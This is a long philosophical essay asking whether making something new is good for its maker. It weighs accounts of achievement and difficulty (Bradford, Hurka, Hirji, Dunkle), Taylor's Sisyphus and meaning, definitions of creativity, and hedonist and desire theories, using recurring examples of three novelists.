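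This fits how people feel about failure, but it penalises ambition. Dora could have avoided the badness of failure by aiming lower and writing the same book. Hirji objects to a similar proposal, that achievement requires reaching one's goal, because it would have the "perverse" result that people achieve more by limiting their ambitions.

### Counting the steps

Thomas Hurka agrees that difficult activities are good in themselves, but his explanation does not appeal to the will. In his half of *Games and the Good* (Hurka and Tasioulas 2006), he starts from Nozick's experience machine. He thinks people in the machine lack two parallel goods, knowledge and achievement. Both require a match between a person's mind and the world that is not just luck. When she knows something, her mind matches the world, and when she achieves something, she has made the world match her mind.

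Hurka thinks knowing a scientific law that explains many facts is better than knowing the number of grains of sand on a beach. Similarly, he thinks achieving a goal is better if we have to achieve many other goals on the way to it. He offers a simple scoring system, which he admits is artificial. Each goal a person achieves is worth one unit, plus one more for every goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose Hannah's novel needed a plot and a set of characters, and each of those took two smaller steps. The four small steps are worth one unit each, the plot and the characters three each, and the novel seven. The total is 17 units, compared with seven for seven unrelated errands.

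Hurka would consider an activity more valuable if it involves different kinds of steps, requires precision, or has a goal that covers more time or more objects. These features also make an activity harder, since every additional step is another place to go wrong. He thinks artistic work has many of these features. On one modern view, a painting or novel is beautiful because its parts form a coherent whole, so an artist who makes something beautiful has to deliberately create many complex relations among them.

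Under this system, a score depends on how many steps someone completes, not how hard they find them. If Tom worked out the same kind of plot and characters as Hannah, only faster, he also gets 17 units. He would score less only if the whole book had occurred to him at once. Dora's score depends on what she was trying to do. Hurka counts only goals that people reach, so if she wanted to write a good novel, she loses the seven units at the top and keeps at most ten for whatever she got right along the way.

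Hurka also thinks it is better to achieve a good goal than a trivial one. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who spends his life working to preserve Venice. Parfit thinks the man's life was better if Venice survives after his death because of his work than if the city is destroyed. Bramble would disagree. On Hurka's view, Hannah and Tom's achievements are better if good novels are good in themselves. In *The Elements of Well-Being*, Hooker follows Hurka in ranking extended and difficult achievements above narrow and easy ones, but adds that a narrow achievement can do a person more good on balance if it brings her more pleasure or closer friends.

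### A world with only games left

Hurka turns to games to find out whether a process can be good when its goal is not. He takes his definition from Bernard Suits's 1978 philosophical dialogue *The Grasshopper* (third edition, 2014), which describes playing a game as "a voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but accepts a rule against carrying it there, because without such rules there would be no golf. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine is not playing a game, since he would gladly use one.

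Suits's hero is the grasshopper of Aesop's fable, who played all summer while the ant worked. Suits defends him by describing a utopia in which everyone has everything they need without working. Suits argues that playing games would be everyone's main pursuit there and is therefore the supreme good. One of his characters could order a house by telepathy but builds houses by carpentry because it takes more skill.

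Hurka thinks games show one kind of good very clearly, though he doesn't think they are the supreme good. A ball in a hole is worth nothing in itself, so if playing golf well is good apart from the fun, the value must lie in how the ball got there. Hurka therefore rejects Aristotle's view that the product is better than the activity. He thinks Marx rejected it too, in expecting people to keep producing things for the sake of producing them once scarcity ended. In the New Statesman (2019), Hurka applied the point to art, writing that creating art is more admirable when it is hard.

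Bradford also imagines a utopia. *The Competition Account of Achievement-Value* (Dunkle, 2019) describes it as a place where everything anyone needs is available at the touch of a button and a pill cures boredom. Bradford thinks people there would still set themselves challenges, so they must find something worthwhile in difficulty itself. This is the argument from preference again, and Silverstein could reply that past pleasure had trained people to want hard work.

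Hurka thinks that utopia would lack an important good, since people could go through all the procedures of farming but would not be feeding anyone who would otherwise go hungry. Novelists would lose less than farmers. A button might supply any number of good novels, but Hannah couldn't have ordered hers, because she didn't know what was in it until she had written it. Writing doesn't fit Suits's definition of a game very well, because a golfer gives up an easier way of getting what he wants, and Hannah may not have had one.

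John Tasioulas replies, in his half of the symposium with Hurka, that the main good in games is play, not achievement. A later essay, *Games and the Good Life*, defends the intermediate position that play sometimes gives an achievement its value and an achievement sometimes makes the play more valuable. If Tasioulas is right and writing is like a game, Tom's summer may have been better for him than Hannah's ten years were for her.

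### Effort that does no good

If difficulty is good in itself, people seem to have a reason to wash their clothes in a basin with a washboard. Bradford accepts this but thinks they nearly always have better things to do, including more valuable achievements. Bradford adds that people do choose needless difficulty in their free time, when they bake bread or brew beer although they could easily buy better. Hobbies are good evidence here, because people mostly take them up for their own sake. But someone who bakes bread may put up with the difficulty because they enjoy baking or like having made the loaf.

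Dunkle gives a harder case, in which a writer injects capsaicin, the substance that makes chillies hot, under his skin before starting an academic essay. Writing now takes more effort, so it should be a greater achievement. Bradford replies that people usually write less competently when they are in pain, and that value as an achievement isn't the only thing that matters. The first reply doesn't apply to a writer who is just as competent in pain, and Dunkle finds it hard to believe that this writer achieves any more by being in pain.

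Von Kriegstein (2017) has a better reply in *Effort and Achievement*. He holds that effort adds to an achievement unless the person believes it does nothing for her chances of success. Hannah's abandoned drafts count because she thought each might work. If she had kept polishing a draft after deciding it was hopeless, that effort would not have counted. The capsaicin does not count either, unless the writer thinks it helps.

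Hirji's objection is about where the difficulty comes from. In an example adapted from Virginia Woolf's *A Room of One's Own*, a brother and sister in Elizabethan England have the same talent for poetry. William goes to school and then to London, and he writes masterpieces. Judith's family keeps her busy with chores and marries her off against her will, and she writes middling sonnets on scraps of paper. Suppose both make the same total effort, but William spends his revising his lines, while Judith spends much of hers finding time to write and convincing herself that writing isn't a silly distraction. On Bradford's account, the two achievements have the same essential value. The account also implies that if Judith struggled more than William, her achievement has more essential value than his, and more than the better poems she would have written in an easier life.

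Bradford can reply that it is deeply impressive that Judith writes anything at all, and that our intuitions don't reliably separate an achievement's essential value from its overall value. Hirji agrees that Judith is impressive but thinks this reply leaves out the tragedy of her never becoming the poet she could have been. Hirji seems right. If Hannah's ten years were hard because she struggled to make the plot work, the difficulty was part of writing the novel. If they were hard because she was also nursing a sick parent, the difficulty shows her determination, but it is strange to say that it made the writing more valuable.

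Hirji keeps Bradford's conditions of process, product and competence, but replaces difficulty with the requirement that an achievement test the limit of one of the person's characteristic capacities. These probably include reason, physical ability, creativity and the will. People can fully exercise the will just by trying hard, but to fully exercise their creativity they have to make something that reflects their talent.

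Hirji's account gives no single ranking of the three novelists. Hannah and Dora both did well in terms of will, and Tom did not. In creativity, Tom did as well as Hannah if they are equally talented. We can't judge Dora's creativity until we know what she was capable of. If she could have written a much better book, her creative achievement was small. But Hirji also discusses two songwriters, one gifted and one not, who work equally hard and write the best songs they can. The gifted one's songs are beautiful and the other's are mediocre, yet Hirji judges the two achievements equal in value. By the same reasoning, if the bad novel was the best Dora could do, she achieved as much as Hannah. This is surprising from a critic who wants the worth of the product to count. The product seems to matter to Hirji mainly as an expression of the maker's ability, rather than for its own quality.

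### Writing with ease

Tom's case is a problem for anyone who thinks that effort makes achievements valuable. Bradford discusses a similar case, in which a violinist plays a very difficult Paganini caprice without effort. The performance would be an achievement for most violinists, but Bradford says it isn't one for him. Someone who holds the effort view could reply that his real achievement was becoming so good. Hirji answers that if the violinist had injured his wrist before the concert, he would have achieved less, although he would have practised just as much. Hirji also thinks the violinist could be proud of playing the piece *easily*, since that shows how far he has developed his skill.

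Dunkle adds two painters, Helga and Liam, who have identical careers and the same patient daily routine. Then Helga, working with less effort than usual, paints a picture that starts a new movement, and Liam doesn't. Both have become artists who work with ease, so having become one can't explain why Helga achieved more.

Von Kriegstein replies that when we admire effortless success, we admire ability and not achievement. He remembers that at college people were especially impressed by students who did well without working. On this view, Tom's novel is evidence of a rare gift, but Hannah achieved more by writing one as good without that gift.

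Von Kriegstein also argues that work can feel easier than it is. In his example, Billy and Liz are equally good at maths and get the same mark in a test. Billy enjoys it, but Liz keeps wanting to think about the novel she is reading, and she is exhausted afterwards. Von Kriegstein thinks both put the same mental resources into the maths, even though only Liz seems to have made an effort. Liz also had to resist temptation. On this view, people in flow are working very hard with nothing tempting them to stop. If Tom's summer was like that, he made more effort than he noticed. This doesn't help Bradford much, because Bradford sometimes describes effort as a struggle against inner resistance, and Tom had nothing to resist.

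"Effort" is ambiguous in another way. It can mean the amount of mental and physical resources someone puts into a task, or the share of her available resources that she uses. Von Kriegstein thinks the share matters more, because it measures how close a person came to her limits. This explains why swimming 1,000 metres is a greater achievement for a nine-year-old than for Michael Phelps.

Von Kriegstein measures the share against all the effort the person could have made between adopting the goal and the last moment at which she could still reach it. For a novel with no deadline, that moment is the writer's death. So if Hannah had died a week after finishing, her novel would have taken a larger share of the effort available to her, and it would have been a greater achievement than if she had lived to ninety. Von Kriegstein accepts this kind of result, arguing that she would have put more of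 herself into the book.

### What it would have cost someone else

Dunkle keeps the idea that difficulty makes achievements valuable but measures difficulty by other people's effort rather than the achiever's own. To judge Hannah's novel, we compare the effort an average novelist would need to write one like it with the effort an average novelist puts into an average novel. The more the first exceeds the second, the greater Hannah's achievement.

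This makes Tom's and Hannah's achievements equally great. Dora's is worth very little, since an average novelist could write a book that bad without much trouble. The capsaicin adds nothing, because other writers don't inject themselves with it. Dunkle also considers the guitarist Django Reinhardt, who lost the use of two fingers and became one of the great jazz players. Dunkle does not think the injury made Reinhardt's music a greater achievement, but counts learning to play again as a separate achievement, which we shouldn't compare with learning to play with four fingers.

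Dunkle's account drops the competence condition, which weakens it as an explanation of why creating is good for the creator. It implies that a treasure-hunter who follows a dowsing rod and stumbles on well-hidden treasure has achieved something great. Dunkle replies that great achievements often involve luck, as when a batter misjudges both the pitch and his own swing and hits a home run because the errors cancel out. But the batter had years of practice. A novelist who produced a masterpiece by shuffling sentences at random would also have outdone the average novelist, with hardly any thought or skill of her own.

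Dunkle's account also reduces great achievement to being better than other people, so Hannah's achievement depends on how good other novelists are. If the average novelist could write as well as she did with little effort, she would have achieved next to nothing in her ten years, even though she would have solved all the same problems.

According to Hirji, von Kriegstein proposes counting both kinds of difficulty. An achievement can be great because it took a lot of effort or because an average adult would probably fail at it, and the greatest achievements meet both tests. On this view, Hannah's achievement is the greatest. Most people couldn't write Tom's novel, and Dora's took enormous effort. (Dora may pass both tests, since most people who start a novel never finish it.) Dunkle complains that von Kriegstein doesn't explain how to weigh the two kinds of difficulty against each other, and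 without that we can't say whether Tom or Dora achieved more.

### A fine novel with an evil purpose

Suppose Hannah's novel was brilliant propaganda, written to start a massacre, and it worked. Writing it was difficult and she did it competently, so on Bradford's account it was an achievement and had the value that all achievements have. Bradford accepts that achievements can be evil, and gives the example of an art heist.

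We could avoid calling the propaganda good by saying that achievements have value only when their products aren't bad. Bradford calls this "schoolmarmish", because an impressive practical joke would then be worth nothing as an achievement. Bradford instead proposes that combining a good process with an evil product is itself bad, in addition to the badness of the product. Von Kriegstein objects that a sufficiently impressive atrocity could still be good overall, which is the result Bradford wanted to avoid. Hurka offers people who share this worry a weaker claim, that difficulty adds value only when the aim is good or neutral.

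The objection is less serious if the question is about wellbeing. A villain's achievements, like a villain's good health, may be good for the villain and bad for everyone else. Someone could hold that writing the propaganda was good for Hannah in one respect and that the world would have been far better without it. But this reply works only if an achievement's value makes it good for the person who achieves it, and Hirji deliberately leaves open whether it does.

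### Is the will worth perfecting?

Bradford's argument depends on the claim that exercising the will is good in itself. By Bradford's two tests, a capacity is worth perfecting if nearly everyone exercises it almost unavoidably and if exercising it seems worthwhile. The will easily passes the first test, but von Kriegstein is less sure that it passes the second. He suspects that many readers who agree that a good will is worth having are thinking of Kant's sense of the term, which is choosing what is morally right. Bradford means something more like Nietzsche's will to power, which a person could exercise to the full by being very stubborn.

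Hirji adds that the will is an odd capacity, because misfortune never prevents anyone from exercising it and only provides more opportunities to do so. As a result, a child who struggles with a simple equation achieves as much as a mathematician who puts the same effort into discovering a proof. Some will like this equality, but it makes the difference between the equation and the proof irrelevant to the essential value of what each did.

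It is also unclear how many people find effort worthwhile for its own sake. The students in Kiper and colleagues' survey who favoured the hard way may have valued it for its effect on their character. Dunkle says an artist wouldn't regret an ambitious project simply because it was hard, and wouldn't clearly prefer an easier one with the same results. But an artist might turn down the easier project because it was less interesting.

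To separate effort from interest, suppose Hannah could write her novel in two ways. In both, she tries the same plots, rejects the same drafts, makes the same discoveries and gets the same total pleasure. In one, she also has to force herself to her desk every morning. If exercising the will is good in itself, she has some reason to choose that way, but it is hard to see what the reason would be. She would lose a great deal, however, if somebody else solved the problems of the plot for her, even if copying out the solutions took just as much willpower. This favours Hurka's explanation over Bradford's. Difficulty seems to matter mostly because of the thinking that difficult work requires.

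Hurka's explanation does not give creating a special value, though. Clara, who spent her evenings learning very hard pieces composed by others, also had to reach many varied and precise goals in the right order. If her pieces required as many steps as a novel, he has no reason to rank Hannah's ten years above ten years of Clara's practice, unless the novel is a better thing to have produced than the performances. Hirji lists creativity as a separate capacity, but doesn't explain what a novelist exercises that Clara doesn't at the piano.

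## Does making something new matter apart from its difficulty?

Even if Clara's ten years at the piano took as much effort and skill as Hannah's novel, Hannah wrote something that hadn't existed before, while Clara played pieces that were already published. The philosopher Richard Taylor came to believe that creating something new is what gives a life meaning, although he had once argued for nearly the opposite.

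### Sisyphus and the temple

In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, though it always rolls back down. Taylor, in *The Meaning of Life* (1970), took this as a picture of meaningless existence and asked what would give it meaning. He first supposed that the stones stay at the top and become part of a beautiful, lasting temple. The work would then have a point, but once Sisyphus had finished, he would face what Taylor called "infinite boredom", with nothing to do for eternity except look at the temple.

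Taylor preferred a different change, in which the gods give Sisyphus a substance that makes him want to roll stones. Nothing comes of the work, but he is always doing what he most wants to do, which Taylor thought was as near to heaven as we can hope to get. He wrote that "just the building, and not what was finally built" gave meaning to the lives of a lost civilisation's builders while they lived, even if they might wonder what the point had been if they saw archaeologists digging up their broken pots. By this standard, a person who badly wants to roll stones has as meaningful a life as a novelist.

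Taylor later gave up this view for two reasons, which Metz (2002) sets out in *Recent Work on the Meaning of Life*. First, the gods put the desire to roll the stone into Sisyphus, so it isn't truly his. Second, even if he had come to want this on his own, it would be absurd to call a life of rolling a stone meaningful. The second is more serious, because a defender of the 1970 view could answer the first by requiring that people form their own desires.

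In 1999, Taylor, in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, changed the story one step at a time:

| Change to the story | What it tests | Taylor's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The stone is only a pebble | Effort | Still meaningless |
| He takes up a new stone each time, and they stay there in a growing pile | A lasting result | Still meaningless |
| A drug makes him enjoy the work | Enjoyment | Contented, but still meaningless |
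| Other people build the stones into a magnificent temple, and he never knows | A worthwhile product | Some improvement, but no more meaning than the life of an ox |
| He sees the temple rising and understands his part in it | Knowledge of the product | Better, but still a slave's life |
| He places the stones himself, following a plan that he alone thought of | Authorship | Meaningful |

In the last step, Sisyphus both stops being a slave and becomes the architect. We can separate these changes with two more versions. In one, he freely chooses to spend his life laying stones for a temple somebody else designed. In the other, the gods force him to design temples and won't let him stop. The free mason's life doesn't seem meaningless, so freedom probably accounts for part of the improvement. But the captive architect also seems better off than a slave who merely understands someone else's plan,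 which suggests that authorship matters too.

Taylor's steps don't show whether creating has to be hard. He remarks that meaningful tasks are nearly always hard, but his pebble example shows only that a pointless task stays pointless when it is easy. Suppose the temple's stones were as light as pebbles and Sisyphus thought of the whole plan in an afternoon. The temple would be just as beautiful and just as much his own idea. If Taylor is right about the last version, Tom's easily written novel should give his life as much meaning as Hannah's gives hers. Bradford, who thinks achievements are good because they are difficult, would disagree.

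The product does have to be worthwhile. Taylor mentions a man who spent his life making an enormous ball of string, and denies that this gave the man's life meaning, however satisfying he found it. But by 1999 Taylor seems to have forgotten the boredom of having nothing left to do. An architect who has finished his last building has as little to do as the Sisyphus of Taylor's 1970 essay. In that essay, Taylor said that what counts is being able to begin "a new task, a new castle, a new bubble". If we combine the two essays, a meaningful life requires continuing to create things, not just having created something once.

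### Only Beethoven

Taylor explained why newness matters in *Time and Life's Meaning* (1987). Moncavo's *Do desejo à criatividade* ("From desire to creativity", 2020) compares this work with the 1970 essay. Taylor thought that a world without rational beings would only repeat itself. Spiders, for example, have always made the same kind of web, however intricate. In his view, only a being that can think of something and then carry it out brings anything new into the world. He added in 1999 that a great work could have come from only one person, so although many people have composed sonatas, only Beethoven could have composed his.

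Moncavo objects that nature produces plenty of new things, including dinosaurs and life itself. Some animals also seem to invent. In one experiment, dolphins watched a diver carry weights one at a time to a device that released a fish. When the researchers moved the weights further away, the dolphins worked out for themselves that they could carry several at once. Moncavo therefore asks why newness should count only when somebody intended it.

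If what matters is how much novelty the world contains, Taylor has no good answer. But if the question is what makes a life go well or have meaning, someone has to be living that life. A snowflake with a new shape has no maker whose life it could improve. The dolphins are a better objection, and Taylor should probably have admitted that they create a little.

Moncavo's objection to the claim about Beethoven is harder to answer. Two students given the same topic never write the same essay, yet Taylor would hardly call every student essay a creation. If being unrepeatable is enough to make something a creation, nearly everybody creates. Otherwise, what counts as a creation must depend mostly on greatness, and then few people have meaningful lives. Madigan (2013), in *Sisyphus Rocks!*, takes Taylor to accept that few people do, so that anyone who can roll a stone but can't build a temple may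 be unable to have a meaningful life.

Taylor himself wavered on how rare creative power is. Landau, in *Perfectionism and Non-Perfectionism in Camus's Myth of Sisyphus*, points out that Taylor calls it "no common possession" but also says that it sometimes appears in "quite mundane things". According to Moncavo, these include witty conversation, a brilliant chess move and, Taylor's favourite, bringing up a fine family. The view that mundane things can be creative is more believable. If Sisyphus had used his stones to build even a garden wall of his own design, that would have been better than a heap. Most philosophers agree that meaning comes in degrees, so a wall can add some meaning even if a temple adds more.

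But creating doesn't seem to be the only thing that gives life meaning. Metz reports that among philosophers who think meaning depends on more than a person's attitudes, few deny that creative work provides it, but many think other things do too, since compassion and helping people seem to be enough. A nurse who looks after her patients well for forty years and never writes a song has not wasted her life. Her example refutes Taylor's claim that anything short of creativity lacks meaning, but creating might still be good for its own sake.

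### Meaning and wellbeing

In 2018, David Matheson described meaning as superlative final value, roughly the highest kind of value that a life can have for its own sake, and argued that on this description Taylor's theory is more convincing than its best-known rivals. A defender of Taylor could therefore reply to the example of the nurse that looking after patients is good for its own sake, but not in this highest way. However, this reply implies that a composer's life has a higher kind of value than the life of a woman who brings up three orphans, which is hard to believe.

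Matheson (2015), in *Fundamentality and Extradimensional Final Value*, compares meaning to depth. A square has no depth, however large we draw it, and a life could be full of other goods and have no meaning. If this is right, no amount of pleasure could replace the meaning that someone gets from creating. Matheson (2022) argues in *Meaning in the Pursuit of Pleasure* that people can still find meaning in pursuing pleasure, but that this gives us no reason to take hedonist theories of meaning seriously.

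A hedonist about wellbeing can accept the comparison with depth. She can say that the drugged Sisyphus has a meaningless life but is extremely well off. Taylor doesn't dispute that he is contented. Taylor first held that wanting is enough for a meaningful life and later that it isn't, but both theories are about meaning, so neither contradicts the hedonist.

Whether she can treat meaning and wellbeing as separate values depends on how they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007) gives two reasons to think they differ. First, people often feel that the reception of Van Gogh's paintings after his death added meaning to his life, although only the living seem to have wellbeing. Second, a person who sacrifices her own good to help others may gain meaning while becoming worse off. A minority, including Matthew Hammerton, hold that meaning is a matter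 of objective wellbeing. They could reply that Van Gogh's fame only made more people aware of the meaning his life already had.

Taylor might have sided with the minority. He thought the question about meaning was the one the ancient Greeks asked about *eudaimonia*, which he took to mean human goodness and personal excellence, and he complained that people mistranslate it as "happiness". But to use Sisyphus against a hedonist, he would have to show that this excellence is good for Sisyphus himself.

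We could test this by choosing a life for a friend, purely for her own sake. If she could either roll stones contentedly for ever or design temples in misery for ever, many of us would hesitate, and some would choose the stones. If she would be equally contented either way, most of us would choose the temples. That suggests we think creating is good for her, but Weijers and Nicholls's "freebie problem" arises again. Since she would lose no pleasure by designing temples, we might choose them just in case they matter. Taylor's story is therefore no stronger than the experience machine as evidence about wellbeing, although it is much more clearly about creating.

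### New and valuable

Taylor required the temple to be beautiful as well as new, and most psychologists define creativity in a similar way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) sets out the standard definition, that a product is creative if it is both new and valuable. A random string of letters may be new, but few people would call it creative, and those who defend the value requirement often cite Kant's remark that there can be "original nonsense".

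The condition about value is much disputed, because people also speak of creative accounting and creative murders. Pearson (2020), in *The Value of Malevolent Creativity*, surveys responses to such cases. David Novitz denies that they are creative and calls them "ingenious destructiveness". Arthur Cropley and colleagues say that a creative product only has to serve its maker's purpose. Berys Gaut objects that a terrorist plot would then stop being creative if the police foiled it, although the idea would be the same. Gaut proposes instead that a creative thing has to be good of its kind, so a foiled plot can be creative if it was good as a plot.

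Hills and Bird (2018), in *Creativity Without Value*, reject the condition that something must be valuable to be creative. They imagine a torturer who invents a new version of the rack that kills its victims too quickly. The new rack is a bad thing, a bad instrument of torture, and useless to the torturer, but he still used his imagination to invent it. They also discuss William Herschel, who discovered Uranus but thought that the Moon was rather like the English countryside. The same powerful imagination gave him both ideas, so Hills and Bird find it unrealistic to call only one of them creative. They define creativity as a disposition to use the imagination to come up with many new ideas and to carry them through.

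Pearson replies that Hills and Bird have the explanation backwards, since we call people creative because of what they make. In his view, the value lies in the surprise, akin to wonder or curiosity, that an original thing gives whoever calls it creative. This may explain why "creative" sounds like praise even when the thing is dreadful. But this is a value to the audience rather than to the maker.

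Even if the standard definition is right, it can't show that creating is good for the creator. A lifesaver by definition saves lives, and saving lives is valuable, but it may not be good for the lifesaver, who may drown. Similarly, if a song has to be valuable to count as creative, then any creative song the nurse writes is valuable, but writing it may have done her no good. Adding to the definition that the work must benefit its maker wouldn't help, because we couldn't call the nurse creative without first finding out whether she had benefited, which is the question we started with.

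Rejecting the condition doesn't show that making something new has no value in itself. In *Against Creativity*, Hills and Bird conclude that creativity has instrumental value at most, and that being more creative is often in tension with producing things of value. Their examples show that creativity doesn't guarantee a good product, but not that inventing was worthless to the inventor. In *Creativity Without Value*, Hills and Bird allow that it may be fulfilling even when the product is no good. They have stronger evidence against the claim that creating *always* benefits the creator. They argue that a torturer doesn't improve his life by devising new torments, however satisfying he finds the work, and someone who procrastinates creatively doesn't seem to gain anything either.

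### A creative character

Gaut and Matthew Kieran have both discussed creativity as a virtue, which is another way to connect creating with the creator's own good. In what Kieran calls a minimal sense, a creative person is someone who can make new and worthwhile things. A virtue such as honesty or courage also requires caring about the right things. If the nurse wrote good songs only to annoy her neighbours, she would have the ability but perhaps not the virtue. She would be closer to having the virtue if she could hear that a line was wrong and kept working on it for that reason, even though her friends already liked it.

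Treating creativity as a virtue fits Aristotle's idea that living well consists in exercising the virtues. It also allows that a torturer can be creative in the minimal sense and still lack the virtue. Gaut accepts that methods of torture can be creative, so the virtue can't simply be a talent for producing creative things.

But virtues can badly harm the people who have them. Courage can get soldiers killed, and a composer's refusal to leave a bad line alone may ruin her sleep and her marriage. Aristotle's followers would say that she is still living better in one respect. A hedonist would say that we do admire her, but that we mistake our admiration for a benefit to her. Calling creativity a virtue makes it clearer what might be good about creating, namely a kind of care and judgement. But it shows that these qualities are good for the creator only if we already accept that virtues are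 good for the people who have them.

### Newness without difficulty, and the reverse

An engineer sitting in traffic thinks of a better way to fold a stretcher, and the first one she makes works perfectly. The design took her almost no effort, so on Bradford's account it is hardly an achievement. Whether it was good for her in some other way may depend on how she got the idea. In *The Role of Value in Creative Imagining*, Langkau distinguishes passive creativity, in which an idea just appears, from active creativity, in which someone deliberately uses her imagination to find one. If the idea just appeared, the engineer did little more than receive it, but if she found it by wondering what would happen if the hinge were on the other side, she did the thinking herself, though it took only a minute. That minute seems slightly better for her than an equally pleasant one spent listening to the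 radio, and difficulty can't explain the difference, since the thinking was easy.

By contrast, a man who copies out *War and Peace* in tiny handwriting needs patience and a steady hand for years, but Tolstoy has already chosen all the words. Clara's case is less extreme because, although her score specifies the notes, she has to decide how loud a phrase should be and where to pause.

The philosopher Maria Kronfeldner's idea that creating requires spontaneity helps explain what Hannah does that Clara mostly doesn't. Someone who could foresee exactly what she was going to make would already have thought of it. Gaut agrees, and says that a person acting creatively must begin partly ignorant of the end, the means or both. Hannah had to work out what her book should be as well as how to write it. Clara knew roughly what she was aiming at from the first day, although she still had to find some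 of the means. Hurka's scoring system counts how many goals people reach but doesn't record whether they had to think of the goals themselves.

It isn't obvious that Hannah's life was better for this reason. Someone who loves Bach might spend ten years on his keyboard music and feel no wish to have written anything. Still, if a teacher had made every decision about phrasing for Clara, her playing would seem to have lost something that was good for her, even if she had practised just as hard and enjoyed it as much. Hannah had much more of that same good.

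An ingenious crime combines newness and skill with a bad purpose. Suppose two burglars steal similar paintings from similar museums. One smashes a window, while the other devises a way to carry the painting past the guards unnoticed. We would rather read about the second burglar, but Pearson's account explains this by our own surprise, without supposing that the burglar's life went better. Hills and Bird add that using imagination to do harm makes matters worse. They may be right about the harm to the victims and to the burglar's character. But working out the plan may still have been good for him in one respect, and writing a detective story might have given him the same good without the harm.

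In the last case, a mathematician proves a theorem and then learns a stranger proved it ten years earlier. The philosopher Margaret Boden would say the theorem was new to the mathematician but not new in history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Newton, whose invention of the calculus would have been creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, because Newton didn't copy him. Taylor, by contrast, praised creators in 1999 by saying their works would never have existed without them. That isn't true of the mathematician's theorem or of the calculus.

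A mathematician who independently proves a known theorem does lose something, since she can't claim priority and has told other mathematicians nothing they didn't know. But she tried the same ideas as the first person to prove it and saw for herself why the theorem is true. If the benefit of creating depended on being first, her work could be worth less to her because a stranger wrote the same proof in a letter ten years ago and left it in a drawer, even if nobody ever read it. That may be acceptable for her place in history, and perhaps even for the meaning of her life, but it is a strange claim about how well her life went for her. If making something new is good for its maker, the most likely reason is that she had to work out for herself what to make, and she could do that without being first.

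## Does the creator have to enjoy or want it?

A creator may benefit from working out for herself what to make only if she enjoys doing so, or at least wants to. Two cases in Crisp's 2003 draft of *Hedonism Reconsidered* test this. The first is R, whose life is as much like P's as possible, but without any enjoyment or suffering. R writes a great novel, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, perhaps because she thinks it is her duty. The second is an artist who finds creating acutely stressful but wants the experience for its own sake, perhaps because she believes it is valuable.

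Hedonists have to say that R's novel did her no good, and that the artist's work was bad for her to the extent that she disliked how it felt. Perfectionists, and list theorists who count achievement as a good, can say that both women benefited, though the artist's stress may count against her gain. The other theories have more trouble with these cases.

### A life with the enjoyment taken out

Crisp uses R to defend hedonism, borrowing a method from consequentialists. To test whether equality is good in itself, they imagine a case in which it harms everyone and ask whether it still seems desirable. Similarly, Crisp takes away P's enjoyment and asks whether the novel and the discoveries still seem good for the person who made them. He doubts that they do. He adds that R could hardly care about her own wellbeing, because caring about something involves being pleased or upset by what happens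 to it.

The last point proves little. A severely depressed patient may not care whether she recovers, but recovering would still be good for her, as hedonists agree.

The method is better, but R's life looks bleak mainly because we compare it with P's, and nearly everyone agrees that P is better off. We should compare R with a fourth woman, S, who feels as little as R does and spends her life looking at a wall. If creating is good for people whether or not they enjoy it, R's life is better for R than S's is for S. Many of us would rather be R. That could be because R's work helps other people, so suppose nobody ever sees her novel or her discoveries. R's life still seems to have something that S's lacks, though I doubt a convinced hedonist would agree.

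Even if R was no better off than S, it doesn't follow that hedonism is true. Creating might be good for people only when they enjoy it. It would then benefit P greatly but not R, which would explain why P seems better off than Q, who has exactly P's enjoyments inside a machine. A hedonist has to say that it's a mistake to think P is better off than Q.

### Wanting to write

According to desire theory, creating benefits people who want to create. The stressed artist wants to create and does, so she seems to benefit. R seems to benefit too, since nobody forced her to write.

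Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, argues that "want" has two senses. He takes an example from Justin Gosling, who longed to walk in the country but went to comfort a depressed acquaintance instead. Gosling did this freely, so in one sense it was what he most wanted. In another sense he didn't want to do it at all, because the prospect didn't appeal to him. Heathwood calls the first sort of wanting "behavioral desire", a disposition to try to get something. The second is genuine attraction, and he thinks only this sort matters to wellbeing.

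One of Heathwood's reasons is a case from Warren Quinn, in which a man is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, without any enthusiasm for it. Turning on radios doesn't seem to do him any good. Heathwood also imagines a being that, much like IBM's computer Deep Blue, tries to win at chess but wouldn't mind losing. He thinks such a being gains nothing by winning.

If R writes only from duty, and the novel has no appeal for her, she is like the chess player, and Heathwood's theory has the same implication for her as hedonism. Heathwood thinks she couldn't be attracted to her work without taking pleasure in it, because someone who is genuinely attracted to a thing, and believes that it is happening, thereby takes pleasure in it. He keeps this claim separate from his theory of wellbeing, so a desire theorist could reject it and hold that a novelist might feel drawn to writing for decades,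 never enjoy it, and still benefit.

If the stressed artist makes herself go to the studio because she believes that art is important, she resembles Heathwood's smoker, who resists cigarettes for a month out of prudence. He does what he has chosen to do at each moment, but he has a miserable month. If instead the work itself attracts her, she benefits from doing it. But on Heathwood's view of pleasure, she is then also pleased to be doing it, however stressful it is, so she is no longer an example of someone who creates without pleasure.

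Joyless creators therefore benefit less under desire theory than it first seems. The theory still differs from hedonism about creators who are mistaken, such as the nurse who unknowingly copied her tune. Desire theorists also disagree about whether people must know they got what they wanted in order to benefit, a question discussed in Forrester (2023), *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*.

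### Changing what the writer wants

Many philosophers think desire theory avoids the problem that the experience machine raises for hedonism, because a person who wants to write a novel doesn't get what she wants by floating in a tank. Lowe and Stenberg (2017), in *The Experience Machine Objection to Desire Satisfactionism*, argue that if the machine is a serious problem for hedonism, it is also one for desire theory. They ask whether someone who accepts desire theory should want to form a desire to plug in. Suppose Hannah could replace her desire to write a good novel with a desire to have experiences like those of writing one. She might never satisfy the first desire, but the tank would certainly satisfy the second. If all that matters is getting what she wants, she has a reason to make the change.

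Forrester (2024), in *The desire machine*, imagines a device that changes only people's desires. A minor operation makes a person want everything that actually happens. She goes back to the real world, approves of all of it, and slides into lethargy because there is nothing she wants to change. If Hannah had the operation in her sixth year of writing, with half a novel on her desk, she would come out wanting exactly half a novel. Desire theory seems to imply that the operation was good for her, though she would never write another line. (The gods did something similar to Sisyphus, but at least he went on working.)

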